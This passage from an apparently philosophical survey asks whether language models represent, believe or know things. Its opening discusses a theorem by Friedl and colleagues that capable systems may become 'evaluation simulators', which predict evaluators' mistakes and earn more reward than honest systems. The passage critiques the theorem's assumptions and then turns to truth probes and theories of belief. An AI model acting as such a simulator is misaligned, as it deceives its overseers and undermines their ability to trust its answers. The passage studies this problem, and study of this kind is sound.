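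Friedl and colleagues call the system in step 4 an evaluation simulator. They also prove, under further technical conditions, that every sufficiently capable system will be a simulator if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict. In that case, the simulator earns more reward than an honest system.

The theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training of this kind can't guarantee honesty, but not how often such training would fail. It assumes that the procedure judges systems only by their behaviour and has no preference between those that do equally well. A procedure that tended to produce honest systems, perhaps because they were simpler, would not satisfy step 3, though nobody has shown that honest systems are simpler. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine activations, which the paper suggests using to give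 better feedback.

Other assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in practice: the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, each question picks out one of these variables unambiguously, and the system is never wrong about what it observes. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that has no counterpart in the system's picture of the world. Stich raised a similar difficulty about Fido, who had no concept that matched our word "bone". A system that divided the world very differently from how we do might have beliefs that none of our questions could elicit.

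The training labels for truth probes are ambiguous in a similar way. If people label every training statement correctly, the labels fit "true" and "what people would call true" equally well. A probe could learn to detect either, and the two would differ only on statements that people get wrong.

### Whether language models believe or know anything

Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish whether a language model represents the world from whether it has beliefs and desires. They think the evidence for representation is strong. Activations carry information about the world, and changing them changes the output in the expected way. They also find some evidence that models reason about the world and that the structure of their activations mirrors what the activations represent. GPT-3, for example, was trained only on text, but given examples of numerical colour codes matched with names for shades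 of red, it could predict the codes for blues. Training also selects states that help with prediction, much as evolution selects useful traits.

On most theories, belief requires more than this, because beliefs guide actions towards goals. A model's actions are mainly words, and Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether these are stable enough for goals to explain them. They find the way models play games to be some evidence of such goals, but not decisive, so they leave open whether models have beliefs. Chalmers notes that models often answer the same question differently when the prompt is reworded. He thinks a model may then be making different judgements at different times without having a stable belief, but that consistent answers suggest it does have one.

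Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, grant that language models have instrumental knowledge, which consists of certain abilities, and ask how far this includes the worldly knowledge that people ordinarily have. On their account, a model that completes a task well may have learned the structure of the task, and that structure may reflect things and processes in the world. A model that gives good directions around a city would have instrumental knowledge, and would come closer to worldly knowledge if it relied on something like a map.

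In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson object that attributing knowledge to language models treats them as agents instead of as models. A weather simulation may reproduce a storm's structure in detail, but we say that meteorologists use it to learn about the storm, not that it knows about the storm. The objection is strongest for a system that only produces text for someone else to read, and weaker for one that uses its own outputs to choose further actions, such as running a program, reading the result and correcting its plan. Such a system seems to use its outputs the way meteorologists use the simulation.

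If knowing requires believing, we can't settle whether language models know propositions until we settle whether they believe any. But under the local-state definition, a sensor can know that a house is warm without believing anything, and Yildirim and Paul define instrumental knowledge by abilities, not belief. A model that reliably says that Paris is the capital of France, in any language and wording, could have knowledge in both senses. Whether it has the kind of knowledge Ann has when she knows that the bridge is closed depends on whether hers could also exist without belief.
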